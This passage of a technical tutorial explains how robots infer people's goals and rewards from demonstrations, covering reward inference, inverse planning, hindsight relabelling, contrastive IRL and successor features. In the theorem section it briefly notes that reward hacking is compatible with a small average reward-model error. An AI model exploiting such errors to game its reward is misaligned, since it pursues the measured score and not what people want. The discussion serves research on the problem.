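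Ordinary imitation guards against this by keeping the policy close to what the demonstrator did. Staying close doesn't help if the demonstrator was waving or drawing circles around the wrong place. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest keeping the policy close to the labelled states instead, but leave this to future work.

The people using the model must also behave in the same way as the people it was trained on. A model trained on people who point at the mirror image of their goal learns to predict the mirror image of wherever someone points. If the next user points directly at their goal, the model will confidently predict the wrong place and the robot will go there. The recording would not reveal the mistake, because the hand moves straight to a location in both cases. The café would have a milder version of this problem if it trained its model on its own staff and then let customers use the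 robot.

### The optimality theorem

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, given enough training tasks, reward inference does as well as the demonstrations allow. The demonstrations may leave some doubt about which reward the person has in mind, so the best achievable policy is the Bayes-optimal one, which has the highest expected return averaged over the rewards that remain possible, weighted by their probabilities. The proof has three steps.

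The first concerns what the model learns. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is always the average, so the ideal model predicts

$$\bar r(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(s) \mid T\,],$$

the average reward at each state given the recordings. As the number of tasks grows, the learned reward converges to $\bar r$ uniformly, which means that even its largest error over all states shrinks to zero. The number of labelled states per task can stay fixed.

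The second step shows that $\bar r$ is the right thing to optimise. Returns are sums of rewards, so averaging them over the possible rewards gives the same number as computing the return once with the average reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_r\,[J_r(\pi)] = J_{\bar r}(\pi),$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$. Ollivier's result about tasks that share a label has the same basis.

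The last step bounds how much return is lost because of the remaining errors. If the learned reward is within $\delta$ of $\bar r$ at every state, the policy that is optimal for the learned reward loses at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ relative to the best possible policy. With $\gamma = 0.9$, as in the experiments, this is $20\delta$, so an error of at most 0.1 reduces the return by at most 2. For comparison, Schwarzer and colleagues scaled the rewards to lie between −3 and 3, so returns lie between −30 and 30. The bound uses the largest error, while training minimises the average error. Reward hacking is therefore compatible with the theorem, because with finite data the average error can be tiny while the largest is not.

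Several assumptions are needed. The training tasks must be independent samples from the distribution that the system will face, and the labelled states must cover every state it can reach. Rewards must be bounded, and the spaces of states, observations, actions and network parameters must be compact (roughly, bounded and closed). The functions in the model family must share a limit on how abruptly they can change, a condition called equicontinuity. The family must contain $\bar r$ itself, and training must find the parameters with the lowest possible error. These last two assumptions usually can't be verified for a neural network.

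The experiments do not fully meet these conditions either. Schwarzer and colleagues added a bonus of 5 for success, which makes the reward jump at the edge of the target region. If a demonstration reveals the target exactly, as the displaced ones do, then $\bar r$ has the same jump. The theorem requires a continuous $\bar r$, so it does not strictly apply to that case. The good results there are evidence that the method also works where the theorem does not apply.

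### When a demonstration fits two goals

The theorem is about rewards and does not extend to goal inference, which also learns an average, but of the labels. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture density networks*, warned of a general problem with squared error: the average of several correct answers may not be a correct answer.

The following calculation is a new example and does not come from Bishop or from Schwarzer and colleagues. Suppose a cup has to go on a shelf, and the demonstration is equally consistent with a goal one metre to the left of the centre, $z=-1$, and one metre to the right, $z=+1$. The expected squared error of a prediction $\hat z$ is

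$$\tfrac12(\hat z+1)^2 + \tfrac12(\hat z-1)^2 = \hat z^2 + 1,$$

which is smallest at $\hat z = 0$. A goal-inference model with unlimited data therefore predicts the centre of the shelf, where nobody wanted the cup. Whether this is a mistake depends on how the reward depends on the goal. The table compares the expected reward for putting the cup at the centre with that for putting it at +1.

| Reward for a cup at $x$ | Centre | +1 |
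|---|---|---|
| 1 within 5 cm of the goal, 0 elsewhere | 0 | 0.5 |
| Minus the squared distance, $-(x-z)^2$ | −1 | −2 |
| Minus the distance, $-\lvert x-z\rvert$ | −1 | −1 |

With the first reward, the prediction is useless, although choosing either side at random would succeed half the time. With the second, it is the best possible choice, and with the third, the choice makes no difference. The same model trained on the same data can therefore be useless or optimal depending on the reward, and we cannot tell which from its training error.

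Reward inference averages the rewards instead. For the first reward, the average is 0.5 near each of the two goals and 0 everywhere else, so a policy that optimises it goes to one of them. For the second, the average is $-x^2-1$, which is highest at the centre. Optimising the average reward gives the right behaviour in both cases, without anyone having to specify in advance which kind of reward it is.

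Averaging the labels also gives the right behaviour if the reward is linear in the label. With $r = z^\top\phi(s,a)$, the average reward equals the reward for the average label. Averaging also works when the reward is minus the squared distance, because the only term that is not linear in $z$ is $-z^2$, which does not depend on where the cup is and so cannot affect the best choice. With other rewards, the average goal can be a poor choice. If the goal is +1 with a probability of 70% and −1 otherwise, the average goal is 0.4. When the reward is minus the distance, putting the cup at 0.4 has an expected reward of −0.84, compared with −0.6 for putting it at +1.

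Action inference has the same weakness as the single-peaked policy in Levine's example, so a robot at the centre of the shelf would not move.

Bishop's remedy is to predict a probability distribution with a mixture density network, which combines a neural network with a mixture model and so can give the two goals a probability of 50% each. Anyone who knows $h$ can then compute the average reward, $\sum_z p(z \mid T)\,h(s,a,z)$, and optimise it. But in the Meta-World experiments, an expert policy took the target as input. A robot that has only a policy for each goal can choose the more likely goal, but it cannot work out how bad it would be to miss, so it cannot tell when a compromise would be better.

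A distribution over goals can also show whether it is worth asking the person a question before acting, which an average reward cannot. An average of 0.5 on each side could mean either that one side is worth 1 and the other 0, without the robot knowing which, or that the person likes both equally. The best policy is the same in both cases if the robot must act immediately, but if it can ask first, asking helps only in the first case.

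The published scores are a weak test of this problem. Goal and action inference did notably better than reward inference on some reach tasks, but the demonstrations in those tasks indicated the goal with high certainty, so there was little to average. The score also increases with closeness to the target, as in the third row of the table. If the robot starts at the centre of the shelf, staying there gives a final proximity of 0, while going to +1 gives 1 or −1 with equal chance, which also averages 0. A test that counted only successes would distinguish staying at the centre from going to +1.

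### Learning how people go wrong

An older approach also uses tasks with known rewards, but learns how a person turns a reward into behaviour and then uses this to infer unknown rewards from behaviour. Known rewards help because we cannot tell from behaviour alone what people want and what mistakes they make in pursuing it.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) apply this idea to one kind of mistake, a false belief about what one's actions do. They assume that the user acts almost optimally for the world as the user imagines it, and they find the imagined dynamics that best explain the user's actions on tasks with known rewards. They need several training tasks with different goals, because with only one, a model could explain any action by supposing that the user expected it to lead straight to the goal. A system can then use the learned beliefs to infer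 rewards on new tasks, or to help directly by carrying out the action that has the effect the user expected. When 12 people played a game about landing a spacecraft, the learned dynamics explained their actions better than the real dynamics did.

People make many other mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month before the deadline and still misses it. Modelling errors as random noise does not reveal whether the student wanted to finish earlier or later. Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the entire planning process with a value iteration network, a neural network that imitates the repeated Bellman updates of a standard planning algorithm. It takes a map and a reward and predicts the person's policy. They first trained the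 network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards until its predictions matched the demonstrators' policies. They then kept the network fixed and, on 1,000 further tasks, adjusted the reward until the predicted policy matched the demonstrator's.

The demonstrators were simulated agents on a 14 × 14 grid with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Some were optimal. Others saw only nearby rewards, gave in to small temptations on the way to a larger reward, took detours to avoid such temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type also had a noisy version. Shah and colleagues then planned optimally with the inferred reward and measured what share of the maximum true reward the resulting plan collected. The learned planner averaged 89.5%, compared with 67.0% for the same kind of network trained to imitate an optimal agent and 79.7% for one trained to imitate a randomly erring agent. A variant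 without known rewards reached about 86% when it started from an optimal planner and then learned the planner and the rewards together, but it collected almost nothing without that starting point.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the network plans only approximately. For optimal demonstrators, the learned planner reached 86.9%, while an exact planning algorithm reached 98.1%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss far outweighs the benefit of learning the biases, but their full results are more mixed. Averaged over the six demonstrators without noise, five of which were biased, the exact planner reached 95.8% and the learned one 86.6%. Over the six noisy demonstrators, the exact planner fell to 48.1%, while the learned one reached 92.5%. The exact planner assumed near-optimal behaviour, which worked well for most of the biases but badly for randomness. Learning the planner therefore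 helped when the demonstrators were noisy, as real people are likely to be.

Schwarzer and colleagues reran this benchmark with reward inference added, using the original code for the older methods where possible. The benchmark provides the demonstrator's full policy instead of recordings, so they built a version of their model that takes the action probabilities in every square and outputs the reward of every square at once. They report performance close to the maximum. Their model does not have to imitate planning, so it avoids the source of error that limited the learned planner's performance. It also infers a reward in one pass, whereas the older method must solve an optimisation problem for every new task. They also extended the approach to continuous robot tasks, which the value iteration network cannot handle in its standard form.

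A learned planner could still have an advantage when what people want changes but how they act on it does not, because its model of how people behave given a reward stays valid. A model trained to predict the reward from behaviour also learns how common each goal was in the training data. If nine out of ten past customers wanted the cup by the window, it will predict the window from an ambiguous gesture, even in a new café where most people want the cup by the sink.

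## Inferring goals when the reward for each goal is known

Suppose the café has no record of which spots its customers meant, but has the reward formula $r_g$ for every spot $g$. For each spot, a program can then calculate how likely a person who wanted the cup there would have been to make the recorded movements. Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into a probability for each spot. This method needs no labelled examples, but someone has to supply the assumptions about the demonstrator that a supervised model would learn from data.

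### Planning in reverse

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed this calculation as a model of how people understand each other's actions. They call it inverse planning because it uses a model of how goals lead to actions to infer goals from actions. In their experiments, people watched figures move through simple mazes and judged where they were heading. In the model, a figure can stand still or step in any of eight directions. Until it reaches its goal, it receives a reward of $-1$ for each straight step or pause and $-\sqrt 2$ for each diagonal step. The figure usually takes the best action but sometimes takes another, according to a softmax rule that makes better actions exponentially more likely.

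For a maximum-entropy demonstrator with goal latent $z$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(z\mid\tau) \;\propto\; p(z)\,\exp\Big(\sum_t r_z(s_t,a_t) - \log Z_z\Big).$$

The probability of the trajectory according to the dynamics alone cancels, because it is the same for every goal. To use the formula, we need:

- the set of possible goals, with a prior probability $p(z)$ for each
- the reward $r_z$ for each goal
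- the behaviour model, including how often people do something other than the best action
- the dynamics, which we need to calculate $Z_z$.

A mistake in the set of goals is hard to notice, because the probabilities add up to one no matter which goals are in the set. If the customer wants the cup on the tray and the tray is not in the set, the formula divides all the probability among the wrong spots.

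Baker and colleagues describe a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns round and runs back. She may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand and set off for her next destination. If the possible goals are all fixed destinations, the model treats the turn as an error. They therefore tested models in which the goal can change over time or includes a subgoal on the way. In the extreme case of the changing-goal model, the inference reduces to a simple rule based only on the figure's current motion. The experiments supported inverse planning as an account of how people judge goals, at least in simple mazes, and suggested that people are flexible about what they count as a goal.

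Planning software can make similar inferences. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, start with a set of goals, a prior, and a description of what each action does and costs. For each goal $G$, they run an ordinary planner twice. The first run finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions $O$, and the second finds the cheapest plan that does not. If the costs are $c(G,O)$ and $c(G,\bar O)$, the likelihood is

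$$P(O\mid G) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = c(G,O) - c(G,\bar O),$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent prefers cheaper plans.

In one of their examples, an agent can move only up, down, left or right, and its first move is up. The three possible goals are all above it: one to the left, one straight ahead and one to the right. The move is on a shortest path to all three, but it still favours the goal straight ahead. An agent heading for either side could just as well have started sideways, while for one heading straight up, any other first move would add two steps. With $\beta = 1$, the likelihood of the move is 0.88 for the goal straight ahead and 0.5 for each of the others. With equal priors, the posterior probabilities are 47% for the goal straight ahead and 27% for each of the others.

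This is less strict than an earlier version of the method, which ruled out any goal unless the observed actions were part of an optimal plan for reaching it. In another example, an agent wanders across a grid with six possible goals. The older method would have ruled out all six, while the newer one gradually identifies the right goal.

The method can be slow when there are many goals. In one test, an agent stacked six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, so each inference required 40 plans. With an optimal planner, the true word was always among the most likely words, but an average of six words tied for first place after 10% of the actions, and about two after 50%. Each problem took at least 20 minutes. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took less than a minute, but after half of the actions the true word was among the most likely words only 54% of the time. The method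 also assumes that actions have no random effects and that both the agent and the observer know the starting state.

### Ten routes past two spots

This example shows what the partition function does. Suppose there are ten routes across the café, all equally likely for a person with no goal. Nine of them pass spot A, and one of those nine also passes spot B. If a person has a goal, any route that passes it has its weight multiplied by 10, which corresponds to a reward of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. We see somebody take the route that passes both spots.

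| Goal | Weight of this route | Total weight of all ten routes ($Z$) | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 × 10 + 1 = 91 | 10/91 ≈ 0.11 |
| B | 10 | 10 + 9 = 19 | 10/19 ≈ 0.53 |

With equal priors, B has a probability of 0.53/(0.53 + 0.11) ≈ 0.83. Without the partition function, A and B would tie, because the route has a weight of 10 for both. B is more probable because this is the only route that reaches it, whereas a person heading for A could have taken eight other routes that were just as good and would have passed B only by coincidence.

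The probability of B also depends on the other assumptions. It falls from 0.83 to 0.63 if passing the goal only doubles a route's weight, and rises to 0.89 if passing the goal multiplies the weight by 100. If nine times as many people want A as B, the probability falls from the original 0.83 to 0.35.

Ramírez and Geffner's rule compares only the best plan that fits the observations with the best plan that does not, rather than adding up all the routes. They acknowledge that this is an approximation. If four plans for a goal cost the same and only one fits the observations, the rule gives the observations a probability of one half instead of one quarter. For the ten routes, with a cost of $\ln 10$ for missing the goal and $\beta = 1$, the rule gives B a probability of 0.65. It favours B because B explains the route better, but it does not account for how many other routes lead to A.

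Adding up ten routes is easy, but with four actions and 100 steps there are about $10^{60}$ action sequences. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, use a known alternative. When the dynamics are deterministic,

$$\log Z_z = \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_z(s_t,a_t) - \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the highest possible sum of expected reward and entropy, where entropy measures how varied the actions are. A reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore find $\log Z_z$ by solving the task for goal $z$. Inferring the goal is then about as hard as planning for every possible goal, and there are infinitely many if the goal can be any spot on a table. One remedy is to train a single goal-conditioned network for all the goals at once.

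### Relabelling as goal inference

Hindsight replay stores an episode again with the box's landing place as the target, so the new goal fits behaviour that has already happened. Eysenbach and colleagues show that finding the best new goal for an episode is the same calculation as inferring a goal from a demonstration, except that the agent's own past attempts take the place of the demonstrations.

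They compare two distributions over pairs of a trajectory and a label: that of the agent's actual data, and that of ideal data in which a maximum-entropy demonstrator pursues each labelled goal. Reinforcement learning brings the two closer by changing the trajectories while keeping the labels fixed, whereas relabelling changes the labels and keeps the trajectories fixed. The labels that bring the distributions closest together follow exactly the posterior $p(z\mid\tau)$ given above, including the partition function. Relabelling this way never moves the distributions further apart, because keeping the old labels is always an option. Relabelling changes nothing once the agent behaves ideally.

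A simpler rule would label each trajectory with the task on which it earned the most reward. Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020) explain in *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* that this fails when one task always gives at least 1 more reward per step than any other, because every trajectory then gets that task's label, whatever the agent did. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this with a simulated running robot by adding a constant to one task's reward. Without the partition function, a disproportionate share of the data received that task's label, and the policy they trained on this data performed poorly. With the partition function, the constant made no difference, because it raises $\sum_t r_z$ and $\log Z_z$ by the same amount.

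To keep the computation manageable, Eysenbach and colleagues estimate $Z_z$ by averaging the exponential of the rewards for the other examples in the same training batch. This average measures how well the agent's recent experience scores on each task, which is not quite the same as how easy the task is.

Li and colleagues make a similar comparison with percentiles. They take a random sample of possible tasks and, for each one, count how many of the agent's earlier trajectories the new one equals or beats. The task with the highest percentile becomes the new label. The route past both spots produces a tie, because no other route earns more for either goal. Li and colleagues break ties using the advantage, which is the trajectory's reward minus the average reward that the agent's current policy earns on that task. If the agent still chooses routes at random, its average is 2.07 for A and 0.23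 for B, so the advantage is 0.23 for A and 2.07 for B, and the route is labeled B. But once the agent has learned to reach both spots every time, both advantages are zero and the tie remains. $\log Z$ avoids this problem because its entropy term reflects that there are nine ways to pass A and only one way to pass B.

One of Eysenbach and colleagues' experiments closely resembles the café's problem. They discarded the labels from 900 demonstrations of nine manipulation tasks and used the known reward functions to infer which task each demonstration showed. They then trained a policy to imitate the demonstrations with the inferred task as an extra input. This policy earned much more reward than one trained on the same demonstrations without task labels, which did no better than chance. The approach also worked for goal speeds and linear rewards, where there is no single final state to use as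 a label.

### When the reached state is the wrong label

Labelling a trajectory with its final state is a special case of the same inference. Eysenbach and colleagues derive it from a reward of $-\infty$ if the trajectory does not end exactly at the goal and 0 otherwise. The exponential of the total reward is 1 for the state where the trajectory ended and 0 for every other goal. Only one goal has nonzero probability, so its prior and partition function don't affect the result. They note that this reward makes inference convenient but "is rarely the metric of success that we actually care about".

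*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind hindsight replay. Each goal must have a binary reward, meaning it is either achieved or not, and a function must map each state to the one goal it achieves. The second assumption fails in the paper's benchmark, which is built from the game Craftax and has 512 goals. For example, a player with a stone pickaxe, five pieces of wood and a furnace to their right achieves three of those goals at once.

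An agent in training doesn't have to choose among these goals. Matthews and colleagues train a network that outputs values for all 512 goals and learns about every goal from every step. This is only 34% slower than learning about one goal per step. But a robot that has watched a person still has to infer which goal that person had.

A reached-state label is particularly misleading when the demonstrator passes through the goal and continues. If a customer rinses a cup under the tap and then puts it on a rack, the final state shows only the cup on the rack. Hindsight methods often use every later state of a trajectory as a label, which is legitimate for training because the actions did lead to those states. But for a 200-step recording, this produces up to 200 candidate goals and no way to choose between them. The full posterior can be used to choose, provided that the reward formula also covers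 goals that people pass through, as in the ten-route example. It can favor the tap over the rack because a cup ends up on the rack after many activities but is rarely under a running tap by accident.

A goal can also be a set of states, such as every state with the cup by the sink, whatever the angle of the robot's elbow. In *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026) point out that reaching a state also shows how to reach every set that contains it. They add to the goal a list of zeros and ones, called a query, that marks which variables count, and train the policy on many different queries. On simulated manipulation tasks, this raised the average success rate to 55.0%, from 24.5% with full-state goals. Policies trained with only the right variables reached 60.6%. In a maze where the full state contains nothing irrelevant, all three methods scored between 47% and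 48%, so the improvement seems to come from ignoring irrelevant variables.

In these tests, the query specified which variables mattered. Inferring the query from a demonstration is harder. Suppose a customer puts a cup by the sink with its handle to the left. If people who care only about where the cup goes leave the handle pointing in one of eight directions at random, the demonstration has a likelihood of 1/8 under the goal "by the sink" and 1 under "by the sink, handle left". With equal priors, the narrower goal has a posterior probability of 89%. By the same reasoning, adding the elbow's angle to the goal makes it more probable still, and so does adding each other variable, until the goal is the full state again. To prevent this, we need a prior that favours broader goals or a second demonstration by the same person in which the handle points elsewhere.

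Luck causes a different problem, especially for methods that imitate relabelled trajectories directly. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a version of Connect Four in which the opponent plays perfectly, except that it occasionally fails to block the rightmost column. The first player can always win by playing well to the end, or can try to win quickly by stacking four pieces in that column, which works only if the opponent fails to block. The quick wins come from stacking, so a policy that imitates them will stack too, and the opponent will usually block it.

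*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha et al., 2022) shows that imitating relabelled experience does not necessarily improve a policy, although a simple modification guarantees improvement under some assumptions. The policy can even get worse. For example, suppose a robot can carry a cup to the sink, which always works, or slide it towards the window, which is the only way to get it there. The slide works nine times in ten, and otherwise the cup rebounds and stops by the sink. The robot already chooses the best action for each request, and 1% of customers want the sink.

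In 1,000 requests, the robot carries the cup to the sink 10 times and slides it towards the window 990 times, and 99 of the slides end by the sink. If we relabel the recordings by where the cup stopped, 109 are labelled "sink", and 99 of those show a slide. A policy that imitates them will slide the cup 91% of the time when asked for the sink. Its success rate for the sink falls from 100% to 18%.

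The reached state is equally misleading about what a person wanted. If a customer slides a cup towards the window and it rebounds to the sink, labelling the goal by the reached state gives "sink" with complete certainty. Inverse planning that judges each action by its expected results would favour the window, because a person who wanted the sink would have had no reason to slide the cup.

Relabelling also discards what a failure shows about the original goal. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) describes a rover that sets out for one place and arrives at another. Ordinary relabelling trains the rover to repeat its actions when the second place is the goal, but does not discourage them when the first place is the goal, so bad habits from early training can reinforce themselves. Zhang and colleagues use each trajectory twice, as a success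 for the place the rover reached and as evidence about the place it was meant to reach. They train a network to estimate whether two states are only a few steps apart, and use it to judge how badly the rover missed.

### Contrastive inverse reinforcement learning

An agent that chooses its own goals knows which goal it was pursuing in each attempt, so it can use its attempts as labelled examples to train a goal predictor. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2026) combines this idea with inverse planning in a method called contrastive inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The agent first practises in a simulator without demonstrations or rewards from people. It then receives one demonstration, infers a goal and pursues it without further training.

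The reward for each goal is known because Wantlin and colleagues choose its form in advance. At each step, the reward is proportional to the probability that the next state is the goal. The return is therefore the discounted share of future time that the agent can expect to spend at the goal. The agent gets some reward for passing through the goal and more for staying there.

CIRL has three parts. The first chooses practice goals. It fits a smooth density to the states the agent has visited and picks the stored state where the density is lowest. The agent therefore keeps returning to states it has reached before, but only rarely, which leads it to explore.

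The second part is a goal-conditioned policy. The agent learns it with contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. A real pair consists of a state and action together with a state that followed later in the same trajectory. To make mismatched pairs, the algorithm swaps in states from other trajectories. After enough training, the network's score approximates

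$$f(s,a,g) \approx \log \frac{p(\text{reach } g \text{ later} \mid s,a)}{p(g)},$$

where $p(g)$ is how common the state $g$ is in the agent's experience overall. A high score means that the action makes $g$ much more likely than usual. The policy learns to choose actions with high scores for the goal it receives, with a small bonus for varied behaviour.

The third part is the goal predictor, a network $q(g\mid\tau)$ that takes a trajectory and outputs a distribution over goals. According to the theory, it should learn from the agent's own attempts by maximising the average log-probability it assigns to the goal the agent was pursuing. This is supervised goal inference again, but here the agent supplies both the behaviour and the labels.

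The predictor can learn the effect of the partition function without anyone calculating it. Suppose an agent that follows the maximum-entropy model makes 1,000 attempts with goal A and 1,000 with goal B, choosing one of the ten routes each time. It takes the route past both spots about 110 times when its goal is A and about 526 times when its goal is B. A predictor that learns these frequencies gives B the correct probability for that route, which is 526/636, or 83%.

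#### What the consistency result requires

Wantlin and colleagues prove that CIRL is consistent, which means that training the predictor this way leads to the correct posterior over goals. They also give a two-state example in which forward-backward representations misread a demonstration because they ignore the partition function. The consistency result depends on several premises:

- The demonstrator pursues one of the goals in the set and follows the maximum-entropy model.
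- The agent's policy has reached the maximum-entropy optimum, so that its attempts look like the demonstrator's.
- The agent practises each goal as often as demonstrators have it.
- The predictor can represent the true posterior, and training finds it.

The method chooses practice goals by deliberately favouring rarely visited states, not by how often people want each goal. If the agent practised B nine times as often as A, the predictor would give B a probability of 98% instead of 83%. Practice frequency would matter less if the demonstration left little doubt about the goal.

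In each training batch, the published pseudocode pairs states and actions with goals drawn from later in the same trajectory, then uses the batch to update the predictor. If those goals are the predictor's labels, they record states the agent reached rather than the goals it was pursuing. The route past both spots would then count equally for A and B, and the predictor would again be tied between them. The proof covers only labels that record the goal the agent was pursuing.

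The demonstrations in the main tests also fit the method's assumptions unusually well. Wantlin and colleagues made them with a policy trained by the same contrastive method, but with practice goals drawn from the test distribution. People make different mistakes than such a policy does, and Wantlin and colleagues say that settings with human interaction need further research.

#### Two rival goals

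To simplify the predictor, Wantlin and colleagues let each step contribute separately:

$$q(g\mid\tau) = \prod_t q(g\mid s_t,a_t).$$

They show that the true posterior can also be written as a product over steps, so the product form does not by itself limit the predictor. But in practice each factor is a Gaussian whose mean and variance the network predicts. A product of Gaussians has a single peak, so this predictor cannot represent a posterior with peaks at two rival goals.

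When a demonstration fits goals at −1 and +1 equally well, as in the earlier example, the best Gaussian for a single step has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If all 100 steps are equally ambiguous, multiplying their Gaussians gives a mean of 0 and a variance of only 0.01. The predictor would therefore place almost all its probability within about 0.2 of the centre, even though the cup was not meant to go there. It would also become more confident with every uninformative step. Bishop's mixture density network would avoid the single peak, but multiplying the steps' distributions could still make the predictor overconfident.

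The experiments do not test this case. On the main tasks, the agent can reach every possible goal and stay there, so usually only one goal is plausible by the end of the demonstration. On these tasks, the step-by-step predictor did better than one that processed the whole trajectory at once.

#### Results

The main experiments used three simulated robots. Reacher is a two-jointed arm that moves its tip to a target in a plane, Pusher is an arm that pushes an object to a target, and Ant is a four-legged robot that walks to a target position. For each robot, Wantlin and colleagues recorded demonstrations for 2,000 goals and divided the return of the imitating policy by the expert's average return.

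CIRL scored higher than all the alternatives on all three robots. One alternative copied the expert's action from the most similar state in the demonstration. Two others, including forward-backward representations, first learned general-purpose policies without rewards and then inferred a task from the demonstration. Forward-backward representations did worse than CIRL even when trained on data from the expert or given the goal that CIRL had inferred. Wantlin and colleagues suggest that forward-backward representations are harder to learn because they must cover every possible reward, not only goals.

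Part of CIRL's lead therefore comes from a good goal-reaching policy, not better inference. Using the last state of the demonstration as the goal also worked well on these tasks, as expected when the expert stops at the goal. The causes of the remaining errors differed between tasks. When Wantlin and colleagues gave the policy the true goal, its score on Pusher improved enough to show that most of the shortfall there came from inferring the wrong goal. On Ant, they attribute most of the shortfall to the difference between the goals the policy had practised and the goals in the test. On Reacher, policies trained on self-chosen goals scored almost as well as the expert.

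For these comparisons, Wantlin and colleagues report training each type of policy with only one random seed. The 2,000 demonstrations show how much the score varies between goals, but not how much it varies between training runs. Variation between training runs can be large, as it was in Schwarzer and colleagues' 30 trials of reward inference. CIRL's large lead on all three robots is still some evidence that it is better, but small differences between its variants may be due to chance.

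In another experiment, the experts were not trying to reach a goal state. Wantlin and colleagues trained one Ant to run forward, one to jump and one to flip, each with an ordinary reward for that behaviour. CIRL lost less reward when imitating them than the two general-purpose methods did. Its practice goals on the walking task had been positions on the ground, which cannot describe a jump or a flip, so Wantlin and colleagues widened the goals for these tasks. The new goals included either the body's position in three dimensions and its velocity, or its speed of rotation around each axis. Training took 600 million steps, compared with 30 million for walking to a position.

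With these wider goals, "move forward at this speed" is a single goal, even though it doesn't specify a place to reach. But the designers had to know before training that velocity and rotation would matter. Wantlin and colleagues note that any reward can in principle be turned into a goal-reaching problem if the state includes enough information, but that such a state may be difficult to design. An Ant trained only to reach positions on the ground would still have inferred one of those positions as the goal of the flipping demonstration and walked to it.

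## Goals as weights on reward features

Café customers may disagree about how much it matters that a cup avoids a laptop or arrives quickly, even if these are the only things any of them cares about. Their rewards then share the same features and differ only in the weights:

$$r_z(s,a) = z^\top\phi(s,a).$$

Here the goal latent $z$ is one person's list of weights. A robot needs the features $\phi$, a quick way to find a good policy for a new $z$, and a way to infer $z$ from a demonstration.

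### Successor features

Since the return is a sum of rewards that all have the same weights, we can move the weights outside the expectation:

$$Q^\pi_z(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t z^\top\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] = z^\top\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] = z^\top\psi^\pi(s,a).$$

The vector $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ contains the policy's successor features. Each entry is the expected discounted total of one feature under the policy. These totals depend on the policy and the dynamics but not on $z$, so a learner can estimate them once and then calculate the policy's value for any customer with a single dot product.

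Suppose a robot can carry a cup to a table by two routes. The direct route takes three steps, and the cup passes over a laptop on the second. The detour takes five steps and avoids the laptop. The first feature is 1 when the cup is over the laptop and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 on every step until the cup arrives. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values are:

| Route | Successor features | Value for weights (−5, −1) | Value for weights (−0.5, −1) |
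|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | (0.9, 2.71) | −7.21 | −3.16 |
| Detour | (0, 4.10) | −4.10 | −4.10 |

The first customer prefers the detour and the second the direct route. For a third customer, the robot only needs two more dot products.

As Di Ventura and colleagues explain, successor features satisfy their own version of the Bellman equation,

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s,a) + \gamma\,\psi^\pi(s',a')\big],$$

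with a vector of features in place of the reward. Standard algorithms for learning values can therefore learn $\psi^\pi$ as well.

This gives the value of one policy for every $z$, but the best policy still changes with $z$. Barreto and colleagues store the successor features of several policies. For a new $z$, the robot calculates the value of each action under each stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. If the successor features are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy. However, the search takes longer as more policies are stored, and the result may be far from optimal if none of them suits the new customer.

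The alternative is to train one network $\psi(s,a,z)$ for a family of policies, where policy $\pi_z$ takes the action with the highest $\psi(s,a,z)^\top z$. The network is trained on many weight vectors $z$. Given a new reward, the system uses least squares to fit $z$ to a sample of states and their rewards, and can then use $\pi_z$ immediately.

### Learning the features from the dynamics

Somebody still has to choose $\phi$. Forward-backward (FB) representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, avoid this by learning features from recorded transitions without rewards. They start from the successor measure described earlier, written $M^\pi(s,a,s')$ for the discounted visits to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. FB approximates it for a family of policies $\pi_z$ by

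$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s'),$$

where $\rho(s')$ is the share of the training data in state $s'$. The forward vector $F$ summarises where the policy will go from here, and the backward vector $B$ summarises a state as a place to arrive at. Both have the same fixed length, usually far smaller than the number of states.

To get a policy's value, we multiply its expected visits to each state by that state's reward and add up the results:

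$$Q^{\pi_z}_r(s,a) \approx \sum_{s'} F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s')\,r(s') = F(s,a,z)^\top z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\rho}\big[r(s')B(s')\big].$$

FB uses the reward only to compute $z_r$, an average over the data, and then also uses $z_r$ to select the policy. It trains $\pi_z$ to take the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$, so $\pi_{z_r}$ takes the best action for the reward $r$.

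During training, the algorithm repeatedly draws a vector $z$ and a recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$. It adjusts $F$ and $B$ so that the predicted visits from $s$ match the arrival at $s'$ plus the discounted visits predicted from there. It also updates the policy to match the new values. FB therefore learns the features and the policies together. The features corresponding to $\phi$ are $(\mathbb{E}_\rho[BB^\top])^{-1}B$, and $F$ contains their successor features.

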